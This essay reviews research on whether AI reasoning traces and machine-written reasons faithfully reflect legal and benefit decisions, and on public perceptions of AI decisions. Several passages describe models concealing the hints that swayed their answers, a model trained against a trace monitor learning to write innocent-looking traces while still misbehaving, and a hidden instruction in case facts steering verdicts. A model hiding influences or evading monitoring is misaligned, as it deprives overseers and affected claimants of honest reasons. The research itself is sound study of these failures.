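Both models in Anthropic's test are now old. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models, whose developers publish the models' numerical settings so that anyone can run them. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions, from general exam subjects to graduate-level science, and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

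Much of this apparently large improvement on 2025 may come from the method. DeepSeek R1, which was in both studies, scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that the newer test defined acknowledgment more broadly. Classifying the same traces a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparing rates across studies is therefore risky, and a score of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of a model's reasoning is true.

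The differences between hints within Young's study are more useful. The model acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of traces when the hint supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The rate fell to 53.9% when a Stanford professor supposedly favoured the answer, and to 35.5% when the model had supposedly chosen it in an earlier conversation. An official who types "I think she has a partner" into the prompt, or pastes in last year's decision, gives the model a similar hint. If these results carry over to benefit claims, the official's opinion could sway the draft, and the written reasons would often omit it.

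The text that a claimant receives seems less informative than the trace. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young used a program to search the trace and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". In the 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer, such words appeared only in the trace 55.4% of the time, in both texts 32.4% of the time, and in neither 11.8% of the time. The most extreme model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with such words in 93.0% of its traces and none of its 819 answers.

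Keyword searches are crude because a trace can mention the professor and then solve the problem independently. Nearly all the traces in cases with the professor hint mention him, but another AI model judged that only 53.9% depended on his opinion. Still, traces show the hint's influence far more often than answers do. A benefits letter serves as the answer, so an agency could have a trace on file that shows what swayed the model while the claimant's letter doesn't.

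### Swapping the legal authority

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on the legal authority it cites. This is closer to what a tribunal would want to know than the earlier tests, which were not about law. They asked for a verdict on each case under one authority, then replaced that authority with an unrelated one and asked again, keeping the facts the same.

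In one illustration, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. A model should find that this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but not Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. If it finds a violation when asked about each article separately, the article cited in its reasoning probably had little effect on its answer.

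Sadhu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four sets of legal material and told them to name the authority they relied on. The models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of outputs, but their verdicts changed much less consistently. The ranges below run from the least to the most responsive model. For the two sets of court cases in which the researchers tried two pairs of authorities, the ranges show only the first pair.

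| Material | What the researchers swapped | Verdict changed, full sample | Verdict changed, cases where the correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights cases | Treaty article | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Area of law | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| US case excerpts with the holding removed | Name of the cited precedent | 0.0–21.7% | Not tested |

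An unchanged verdict can be correct. If the prison staff had also beaten the detainee, they would have violated both articles, and if they had done nothing wrong, they would have violated neither. The researchers therefore reran the test on cases where exactly one of the two answers should be yes (last column). A model that applied both authorities correctly would change its verdict every time in these cases, and no model came close. Two coin tosses differ half the time, so even a 50% rate of change is poor evidence that the authority influenced the verdict.

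However, this restriction makes repeated answers hard to interpret. If the correct answers differ and a model gives the same answer twice, one of its answers must be wrong. The article may have had no influence on the verdict, or the model may have applied it incorrectly. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, and some of the models were weak. Llama-3-8B, for example, was correct on only 48.1% of the human rights questions it answered.

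The lowest figures in the table are also the least damaging. They come from the US case excerpts, in which the researchers replaced only the name of the precedent with "Doe v. Roe". A competent lawyer would usually choose the same holding, because the excerpt still contains the facts and much of the law. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may have been redundant.

Rewording the human rights question without altering its meaning also changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts. Using a meaningless placeholder in place of the second authority changed between 10% and 51.7%, and for some models this was more than a real authority changed. That comparison is hard to interpret, since a sensible model might well find no violation of a provision that doesn't exist. But the rewording result suggests that a fair part of the models' apparent response to the law was instability.

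To estimate when each model settled on its verdict, Sadhu and colleagues also converted its internal state at the end of each sentence into a provisional verdict. The models named the authority in their opening sentence, before the verdict settled, and often didn't mention it again. The researchers suggest that naming the authority is boilerplate and that the models then decide based on the facts. They concede that a model could keep using the authority without naming it again, and that their method might miss a verdict formed before the end of the first sentence.

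Each comparison used only thirty cases, and the restricted sample of contracts had twelve at most, so the margins of error are wide. For the model that scored 58.6% on human rights cases, the interval runs from 41.4% to 75.9%. The models were also well behind the strongest commercial systems, which might do better. Swapping the authority requires no access to a model's internal workings, so an agency could run the same test on whatever system it uses. In a separate experiment, the researchers hid an instruction in the case facts demanding a particular verdict, and the models usually gave that verdict, so text in a file can also influence the outcome.

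Even with these doubts, the audit is relevant to the third paragraph of the claimant's letter, which correctly states the legal test for a couple. The models in the audit almost always named the right authority when told to, whether or not it affected the verdict. The paragraph is therefore very weak evidence that the test decided her case.

### Tasks that need written steps

Defenders of reasoning traces reply that hints are too easy to use. A model can copy an answer from its prompt without writing anything down, so its trace need not mention the hint. On a long problem, it may have to write out intermediate results and build on them, like a person doing long division on paper, in which case the trace contains part of the actual calculation. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require a trace. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues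 (2025) see traces as a rare opportunity to detect an AI system's intent to misbehave, but accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

The main evidence that written reasoning helps observers predict a model's behaviour comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Monitorability is how well an observer can predict something of interest about that behaviour, such as whether the model relied on a hint. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, because the trace only has to contain enough clues for the prediction. OpenAI built 13 evaluations and used other AI models as the observers. In almost every setting, observers who read the traces did substantially better than those who saw only the model's actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model run for longer could match a larger model's ability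 and be easier to monitor, though it needed more computation.

Two of OpenAI's other findings are less encouraging for a claimant. An evaluation of whether models tell users what they want to hear produced very low scores, in line with Young's results on social pressure. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped, but observers learned more from the traces the models wrote while answering than from the answers alone. An official who asks a model to explain its decision again and forwards the reply may therefore be passing on the less informative text.

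For a tribunal, then, a trace is more like an internal email than a statement of reasons. It might reveal that the fraud score or the woman's surname came up, but if it mentions neither, that does little to show that they didn't affect the answer.

A long trace can also help a model just by giving it more computation. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers let specially trained models produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering, and the models then solved problems they had previously failed. So even if a model needs a trace to get the right answer, the words in it may not describe the model's reasoning.

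Models are also becoming less dependent on written steps. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute has since tested the model without any written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), it solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about six minutes. The institute's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

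That figure is for mathematics, and nobody has published a similar one for benefit claims. But deciding from an address and an electricity bill whether two people live as a couple doesn't take 40 minutes of unbroken reasoning. A current model could plausibly decide before it writes anything. In that case the argument from necessity doesn't support the trace in her file, because the model didn't need to write out its reasoning to reach the decision.

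The trend probably won't reverse by itself. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models struggled to control what they wrote in their traces. OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't edit its trace can't easily remove evidence from it. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. It also found that models do more reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text in their initial training. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for that link and wants every leading lab to publish its own figures.

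Developers may be able to make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. Observers then became better at predicting unsafe responses from the traces. This is promising for safety monitoring but less so for giving legal reasons, because a good rationalisation is also informative about the output. A long argument in the trace that the woman has a partner would let anyone predict that her benefit will stop, whatever actually caused the decision.

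### Whether people explain themselves any better

Officials and judges may be no better than models at showing how they reached their decisions. Slosser and Olsen wrote that people retrofit explanations to their own behaviour, and psychologists have found a good deal of evidence for this.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied that it could have had an effect when the researchers asked directly. The models in Turpin and colleagues' experiment were also influenced by an option's position but gave other reasons for their answers.

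Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their behaviour from common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, not from observation. A language model learns the same beliefs from human text, which may be why Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of addition. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people's reports can be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and is something they would expect to matter. An official who says that a signed mortgage application convinced her is probably right, but she is much less likely to notice that a high fraud score attached to the file made her harsher.

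To study "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many justified a choice they had not made, and one man said he liked the woman's earrings when the woman he had chosen wore none. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) extended the method to moral principles, using a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers. More than two thirds of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for the opposite of the position they had marked a few minutes earlier.

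The people in these experiments made quick choices with little at stake. A judge who has spent a week on a judgment has notes, the parties' arguments and perhaps colleagues who disagree with her. These should make it harder for her to misremember why she ruled as she did, though the experiments don't show how much harder.

John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019) that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, partly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Like Slosser, they think explanations of automated decisions should cite evidence, beliefs and aims, as people do when they explain their own actions.

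The hint test, however, applies a standard that people already apply to one another. Suppose a judge receives a private note from one side's lawyer, changes her ruling to match it and leaves the note out of her judgment. Psychologists have shown that introspection is unreliable, but nobody would excuse her on that ground. Legal systems generally forbid such private communications and require judges to withdraw from cases in which they have a financial interest. These rules make sense partly because asking a judge what influenced her would not settle the question. So if people are no better than models at explaining themselves, that is a reason to control what goes into the prompt, not to accept the model's explanation.

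### What differs between judges and models

Barez and colleagues give three reasons for expecting more from models than from people. First, investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas developers often use reasoning traces without checking them this way. Second, developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, to write harmless-looking text while it pursues another goal, and people don't normally undergo such training. Third, the law doesn't allow anyone to inspect a judge's thoughts at will, but researchers are free to inspect a model's internals.

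The lack of checking is a fault in how people use models, and an agency could correct it by comparing the letter with the file. The point about training is stronger. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI researchers used a monitor to penalise suspicious traces during training. The model learned to write innocent-looking traces and kept misbehaving. Nobody revises a judge's habits of thought thousands of times until her opinions stop raising objections, although lawyers do learn to write persuasively for results they did not choose. Inspection matters less for now because, as Barez and colleagues admit, the current tools don't scale to the most advanced models.

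A more practical difference is that an agency can run a model again on the same case, which is impossible with a judge, who remembers the first hearing. The agency could resubmit the claimant's file without the electricity bill, without the neighbour's note or with a different surname, and repeat each version a hundred times to allow for random variation. If changing the surname alone restores the benefit, the surname made a difference, whatever reasons appear in the trace. The claimant would then have the kind of coarse causal explanation she wanted, without having to trust the trace.

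Reruns can also miss evidence that mattered. Barez and colleagues describe models that reach the same answer by several internal routes, so that blocking one leaves the answer unchanged. One model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step stating that 12 times 12 is 144. Likewise, a rerun without the bill might still stop the benefit because the address was enough, and a rerun without the address might still stop it because the bill was enough. The agency would have to remove both at once to learn that they mattered. The number of combinations grows quickly in a long file, so somebody has to choose which ones to test.

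A judge's blind spots also affect only the cases she hears, and colleagues with different blind spots hear the others. If one caseworker distrusts people who change their phone numbers, a few dozen claimants may suffer. An agency that sends every claim through one model exposes them all to the same unstated influence. The harm is greater, but the agency is also more likely to find the problem, because it can test the model on sample files before sending any decision letters.

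## How people respond to AI decisions that come with reasons

The housing claimant may well accept her letter even if it omits whatever decided her case. Its three paragraphs read well, and she cannot rerun the model to check them. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested how people react to automated decisions, with and without reasons. Some of their results suggest that the public could come to see these decisions as fair, which would weaken one of the main objections to them.

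How much it would weaken the objection depends on the difference between two kinds of legitimacy. Experiments can measure only *perceived legitimacy*, which is the degree to which people regard a decision or decision-maker as fair and entitled to obedience. *Normative legitimacy* is whether the decision or decision-maker is in fact entitled to obedience. Either can exist without the other. Many medieval Europeans trusted trial by hot iron, in which priests judged the accused by how well the burn healed, and a modern claimant may distrust a tribunal that treated her impeccably.

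### Tyler on why people obey

The psychologist Tom Tyler made the best-known case that perceptions matter. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone about the law, the police and the courts, and questioned 804 of them again a year later. People who regarded the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedure had been fair, not only on whether they had won.

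Psychologists have also identified features that make a procedure seem fair, some of them well before Tyler's book. People want a chance to give their side and to feel that somebody listened. They also want reasons, especially if they lost, and those reasons have to seem sincere and adequate. When a machine drafts the letter, giving reasons that seem sincere and adequate takes very little effort.

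Tyler's evidence is limited because his respondents reported their own lawbreaking, and a survey can't easily show that fair treatment caused the obedience. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep (2017) reviewed research on policing and accepted that people who feel fairly treated also tend to comply, but found little credible evidence that making procedures fairer increases compliance. It is plausible that people obey partly because they think a procedure is fair, but nobody knows how many benefit claimants would behave differently if their letters seemed a little fairer.

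### The robot-court experiments

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether Americans think a human judge is fairer than an AI judge. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people to match the US population. Each participant read one story about a decision against John Smith, aged 25. In the refund story, an arbitrator refused to give him back the $2,500 he had paid for a camera with a smudged lens. In the bail story, police had found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and the court kept him in custody until trial. In the sentencing story, he had robbed a bank, the teller had died of a heart attack, and he received the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

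The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. In the algorithm's version of the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing added 0.30 points and an interpretable decision added 0.31. The gap between human and algorithm did not differ significantly from story to story, although one might expect people to object more to a machine judging a man's blame than to one inspecting a lens. The story affected ratings more than the decision-maker. On average, participants gave about 3.6 to the human arbitrator who refused the refund and about 4.4 to the algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust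 private arbitration.

The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants, and the gap was 0.58 points. The averages below follow from the published regression results.

| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

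Offering a hearing raised the algorithm's rating by about 0.2 points, so people did not see a hearing before a computer as pointless. But it raised the human judge's rating at least as much, so the gap between them did not narrow when both offered one. The same was true of interpretable decisions. The two were rated about equally only when the algorithm offered both a hearing and an interpretable decision and the human judge offered neither.

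Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". The uneven comparison is fairly realistic, because human hearings are expensive and many agencies decide cases from documents alone. If the housing claimant's alternative is an overworked official who never speaks to her, an AI system that questions her about the lodger might seem at least as fair.

To find out why people preferred the human judge, the researchers also asked participants what they believed about the decision-maker. They then estimated how much of the gap each belief accounted for:

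| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| How often it decides correctly | 29.3% |
| Whether it considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| Whether it understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Whether John felt he could put his arguments | 2.0% |

So participants' doubts about the algorithm were mostly about whether it would do the job well, even though the story described both decision-makers as highly accurate. If the estimates are right, the gap could shrink as people see AI systems decide correctly. But these estimates are less certain than the main results, because the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random. They had to assume that nothing other than the few things they could measure, such as trust in legal authorities, affected both a participant's beliefs and her fairness rating.

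In these experiments, "interpretable" meant that the decision-maker had followed a flowchart, and that anyone could work out how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result. Participants read this description but saw no actual reasons. A language model's letter gives plenty of reasons, but with no assurance that anyone could reconstruct the decision from them. The robot-court results therefore don't show how people would respond to the housing letter.

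### Reasons in a refusal letter

In an experiment in Germany, Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people three official refusals. An Afghan asylum seeker could not move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother could not get her daughter a place in a bilingual daycare centre, and a graduate was not admitted to a master's programme in psychology. Half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the other half saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

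The researchers also varied the kind of reason given. The table shows how much each kind raised the fairness rating, on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| Kind of reason | What the daycare letter said | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The agency allocates places under the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Allocation depends on the centres' capacity, so that children get care close to home when they need it | +0.34 | +0.48 |
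| What would have changed the result | The mother might have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Cause of the result | The centres she chose have no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Specific reasons helped both human and automated decisions, but they helped automated ones more. Human decisions scored more than 0.47 points higher than automated ones when the letter gave no reason, an empty reason or only the general rule. The gap fell to 0.21 when the letter explained what would have changed the result, and to 0.17 when it gave the cause. It nearly disappeared in the university case, but a small gap remained in the daycare case. The content of the letter could matter more than who made the decision. An automated letter that gave the cause scored about 0.3 points higher than a signed letter that gave only the general rule.

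As Henning and Langenbach note, German law exempts some automated decisions from the usual duty to give reasons, even though those decisions gain the most from having them. These results make the exemption look unwise.

This is probably the best evidence that the public would accept letters like the housing claimant's. Hers names her address and her electricity bill, and a language model can produce such details for every claimant at almost no cost. But the researchers wrote the reasons themselves, and no participant saw a specific reason that was false within the story or had played no part in the decision. A model that omits what influenced its decision will still write specific reasons, and nothing in the experiment suggests that readers would rate them lower.

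### When empty reasons work

The empty reason in that experiment goes back to a study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues (1978). An experimenter approached people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

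The result is less sweeping than its reputation, because the empty reason made no difference when the experimenter had twenty pages. In that case, 24% agreed whether she gave the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when she said she was in a rush. Langer argued that people respond without thinking to the familiar form of a request plus a reason, until the request is burdensome enough to make them pay attention. Valerie Folkes (1985) doubted that people are this thoughtless even about small favours, because people in her experiments still weighed what the reason was.

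Later tests with machines gave mixed results. Eiband and colleagues (2019) had 30 people use a program that recommended meals, and found that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones, but the sample was tiny and the stakes were low. In the German experiment, the empty reason helped overall, but much less than a specific one, and it did not significantly raise the rating of human decisions in the asylum case. That reason also had some content, since a statement that the agency followed the regulations at least denies that the decision was arbitrary.

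Like the person facing twenty pages, a woman who has lost her housing benefit has reason to pay attention. She will read the letter closely, and a stock sentence about regulations is unlikely to satisfy her. A machine-written letter that gives specific but misleading reasons is more dangerous, because reading it closely won't reveal that they are misleading.

### Human, algorithmic and mixed procedures

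Most agencies that use AI keep an official involved. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 Americans to rate four ways of dividing the work between officials and AI. Each participant considered the same division in three settings: police deciding where to search people for weapons, a school choosing pupils, and an immigration office placing refugees. The scenarios described how officials would decide but gave no outcome.

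| Procedure | Average fairness, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| An official analyses the case and decides | 4.89 |
| A computer analyses it, and the official always does her own analysis before deciding | 5.20 |
| A computer analyses it, and the official only sometimes does her own analysis | 4.84 |
| A computer analyses it and decides, and nobody can override it | 4.64 |

People preferred a computer and a diligent official together to either alone. Perceived accuracy seems to explain more than half of the preference for the combination over the official alone. It explains little of the lower rating for the computer alone, a finding somewhat at odds with the robot-court results. Participants may have disliked the rule that no official could override the computer, however accurate they thought it was.

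The third row is troubling because participants rated this procedure about as fair as one in which the official did all the work, even though they knew she usually relied on the computer's analysis. The small difference was not statistically significant. A person with the formal power to decide seems to reassure the public even if she seldom uses it. An agency could therefore gain most of the acceptance that comes with human involvement just by having someone sign the letters. Whether that person does any real checking is a separate question about how professional reviewers use AI output.

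The participants were online workers, 63% of them men and most with a college degree, so the exact averages may not hold for the general public. People also do not always prefer human decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a survey in which students thought an algorithm fairer than a university admissions committee, and a study in which public employees preferred algorithms for simple tasks and people for complex ones. *Algorithms in the court* also reports that results vary with the task, although people tend to trust human judges more.

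Opinion polls show more pessimism about AI in courts. Law360's *Judges On AI* reports a poll for the National Center for State Courts in which 31% of Americans expected AI to make state courts faster and more efficient, 18% were unsure, and the rest chose a pessimistic statement about trust in court decisions. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites representative German and Dutch surveys in which people considered AI in the legal system especially risky. The low approval in polls is compatible with the small gap in the German experiment, because pollsters ask about AI in general, while the experimenters showed people a particular letter with a particular reason.

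### Race and trust in judges who use AI

In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated that computers might make law seem more impartial, because the public doubts that judges can escape their own prejudices. If he was right, the groups that have suffered most from those prejudices might welcome AI decisions.

In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) surveyed 1,800 Americans, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentence. The judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone. On a five-point scale, participants rated the fairness of the process at 3.44, 3.35 and 3.21 respectively, and their ratings of legitimacy followed the same order. These differences are small, perhaps because most of the questions were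 about judges in general. When participants picked words to describe the decision, such as "honesty" or "biased", they chose far less favorable words for the judge who relied entirely on AI.

The detailed results only partly support the abstract's claim that Black participants saw more fairness in AI-augmented decisions than the other groups did. Black participants gave judges slightly higher ratings overall, whether or not the judge used AI. For a judge who combined AI with expertise, the three groups' fairness ratings were within 0.05 points of one another. For a judge who relied entirely on AI, Black participants gave the highest rating of any group in the sentencing cases (3.49) and the lowest in the bail cases (3.09). The researchers offer no clear explanation for this reversal, which could be due to chance.

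Participants who believed that judges trust AI also trusted it more themselves, and the link was stronger among Black participants. Fine and colleagues infer that a judge's endorsement shapes public trust, but they measured both attitudes in the same survey, so it is also possible that people who already trust AI assume judges do too.

### How readers rate AI-written argument

In the experiments described so far, researchers told people that a machine had made the decision, and mostly wrote any reasons themselves. In other studies, people judged text that a language model had written.

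In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues gave 299 American adults pairs of short moral evaluations, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4, without revealing which was which. Participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every quality, including intelligence, virtue and trustworthiness. When then asked to identify the machine, participants did better than chance. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's evaluations by how well they were written.

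Students had written the human evaluations, so they were fairly easy to outperform. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) used a harder test, comparing GPT-4o's advice with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

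Readers may have been responding to style as much as to argument, so in the pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate before asking people to compare its advice with his. They conclude that trust depends on the quality of the advice and whether readers know its source. This matters for official letters because a claimant who doesn't know that a machine wrote hers will judge it as if an official had written it.

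These models are all old now, and current ones write better. But the ratings measure only whether readers thought the reasoning was good. Moral dilemmas seldom have an agreed answer, so they can't be used to test whether readers would also approve of reasons that sound good but support a wrong conclusion.

Questions with known answers can show whether explanations lead people to rely on an AI system when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. When the model's answers came with explanations, people relied on them more, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model's response included sources or when its explanation contained contradictions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025),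 Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate.

Danry and colleagues (2025) had a model write deceptive explanations for its verdicts on news headlines. These changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than false verdicts given without an explanation. Readers did find logically invalid explanations less credible. But a competent model rarely contradicts itself in three paragraphs, and the housing letter is logical if one accepts that a shared address and a joint bill make two people a couple.

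These researchers tested explanations that came with an answer, not the reasoning traces that models write before answering. A trace is usually much longer, which might raise readers' confidence further, but it might also lower their confidence if it shows uncertainty or changes of direction. An agency that shows claimants the trace should find out which effect it has before calling the disclosure a safeguard.

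### What stories about John Smith cannot show

Most of the fairness experiments use vignettes, short invented cases that participants read and rate. Researchers randomly assign participants to different versions, so they can be confident that a change in the story caused the change in ratings. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that only 12.4% used survey experiments, while nearly 60% relied on surveys. The vignette experiments are therefore among the better evidence available about causes.

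But the people who rated John Smith's bail hearing had no stake in its outcome, and having one may change the rating. In the German data, participants with children rated the daycare refusal slightly less fair than participants without children did, which is weak evidence of this. Actual applicants also know facts that no vignette includes. The housing claimant knows whether the man is her lodger, so she can see at once if the letter gets her circumstances wrong.

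Participants also have to accept as given facts that would be disputed in real cases. Chen and colleagues told them that both judges were highly accurate, and the German letters gave causes that were stipulated to be true. Around a fifth of the robot-court participants could not correctly recall whether John had received a hearing, which probably made the measured effects smaller. None of these vignette studies recorded what people did afterwards, so it is unclear whether a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale would lead to many more appeals or no more.

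Evidence from working systems should settle some of this, but there is little of it. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) mapped 45 AI and data tools in use or development in UK administrative, civil and family justice, and found published evaluations for only a small minority. An agency could gather better evidence fairly cheaply by randomly varying the reasons in real letters, provided all of them were true, and comparing how many claimants understood the grounds, appealed and won.

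### From acceptance to legitimacy

The experiments suggest that most people would accept machine-written decisions that come with specific reasons and a human signature. If so, would courts and agencies be justified in relying on them?

There is a serious case that public acceptance of AI decisions should count. Courts command few police and no armies, so they depend on the losing side to comply with their judgments. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach add that a democratic government must respond in some way to its citizens' preferences about procedure. If citizens are content with a faster and cheaper procedure, an expert who thinks it unfair needs a good argument for overruling them. Critics often cite public distrust as an objection to AI judges, so they can't consistently ignore public opinion if people come to accept such judges.

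The appeal to consistency succeeds, but it doesn't prove much. Distrust of AI decisions is an objection to them because it does harm, for instance by making people less willing to obey. When the distrust disappears, so does that objection. Every other objection remains, because people's willingness to accept a decision doesn't show that it is sound.

A deeper problem is that people accept a decision because of what they believe about it. Chen and colleagues' participants thought a procedure fairer when they believed it was accurate and considered all the facts. Such acceptance resembles a patient's consent to an operation, which carries moral weight only if she knows roughly what the surgeon will do. If the housing claimant accepts her letter because she thinks the address and the bill decided her case, she has not accepted a decision based on a neighbour's note.

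Acceptance would still be useful evidence if people reliably rejected bad decisions, but the experiments on wrong answers suggest that they often don't, because explanations raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. Chen and colleagues warn that officials could use their findings to deceive the public, with long hearings that change nothing and "faux explanations" that are soothing but untrue. Volokh's proposal to judge AI opinions by whether they persuade expert readers at least relies on a better-informed audience.

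The people in these samples were also not the ones whose benefits had stopped. A large majority might be happy with a procedure that treats a small minority badly. The claimant's right to a fair decision exists partly to protect her from that majority, so the majority's satisfaction can't waive it.

People's acceptance of AI decisions deserves more weight when it is informed. None of the fairness experiments told participants how often the system errs, that it would have written an equally convincing letter for the opposite result, or that its stated reasons may omit factors that affected the decision. If people who knew all this still thought the procedure fair, perhaps because the human alternative was slow and no more accurate, their view would be a good reason to permit it for minor decisions.

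Until someone runs such a test, agencies should be wary of treating a lack of complaints as approval. A convincing letter may persuade a woman who really does have a lodger that she has no case. She would then not appeal, and the agency would count her as having accepted its decision.

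## Whether AI systems apply the law correctly, and whether that is enough

A defender of the housing claimant's letter could set aside how the model reached its answer, and whether she finds the letter fair, and point to results instead. If the agency's system decides such claims correctly more often than officials do, more people get what the law entitles them to. The argument runs like this:

1. Courts and agencies must give reasons because doing so makes their decisions more correct and more consistent.
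2. AI systems decide at least as correctly and consistently as people who give reasons.
3. So courts and agencies should accept AI systems' decisions, even if the accompanying reasons don't show how the systems decided.

The claim about why reasons matter is only partly true. Reasons also help the claimant see what to challenge, commit the agency in later cases and, on some views, show her respect. A low error rate does none of this. But a claimant who may lose her home cares a lot about whether the decision is right, and much greater accuracy might be worth losing some of those benefits. Researchers have started to test whether AI systems are that accurate, mostly by giving models cases that human judges have already decided.

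### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, to decide an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The appeal was adapted from a case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding and abetting war crimes because he had supported the army that committed them. The issue on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

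Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the description of the commander. Some judges received an earlier ruling that such proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, while others received one that it was necessary, which supported reversal. In one version the commander deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and in the other he ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. They treated his attitude as legally irrelevant.

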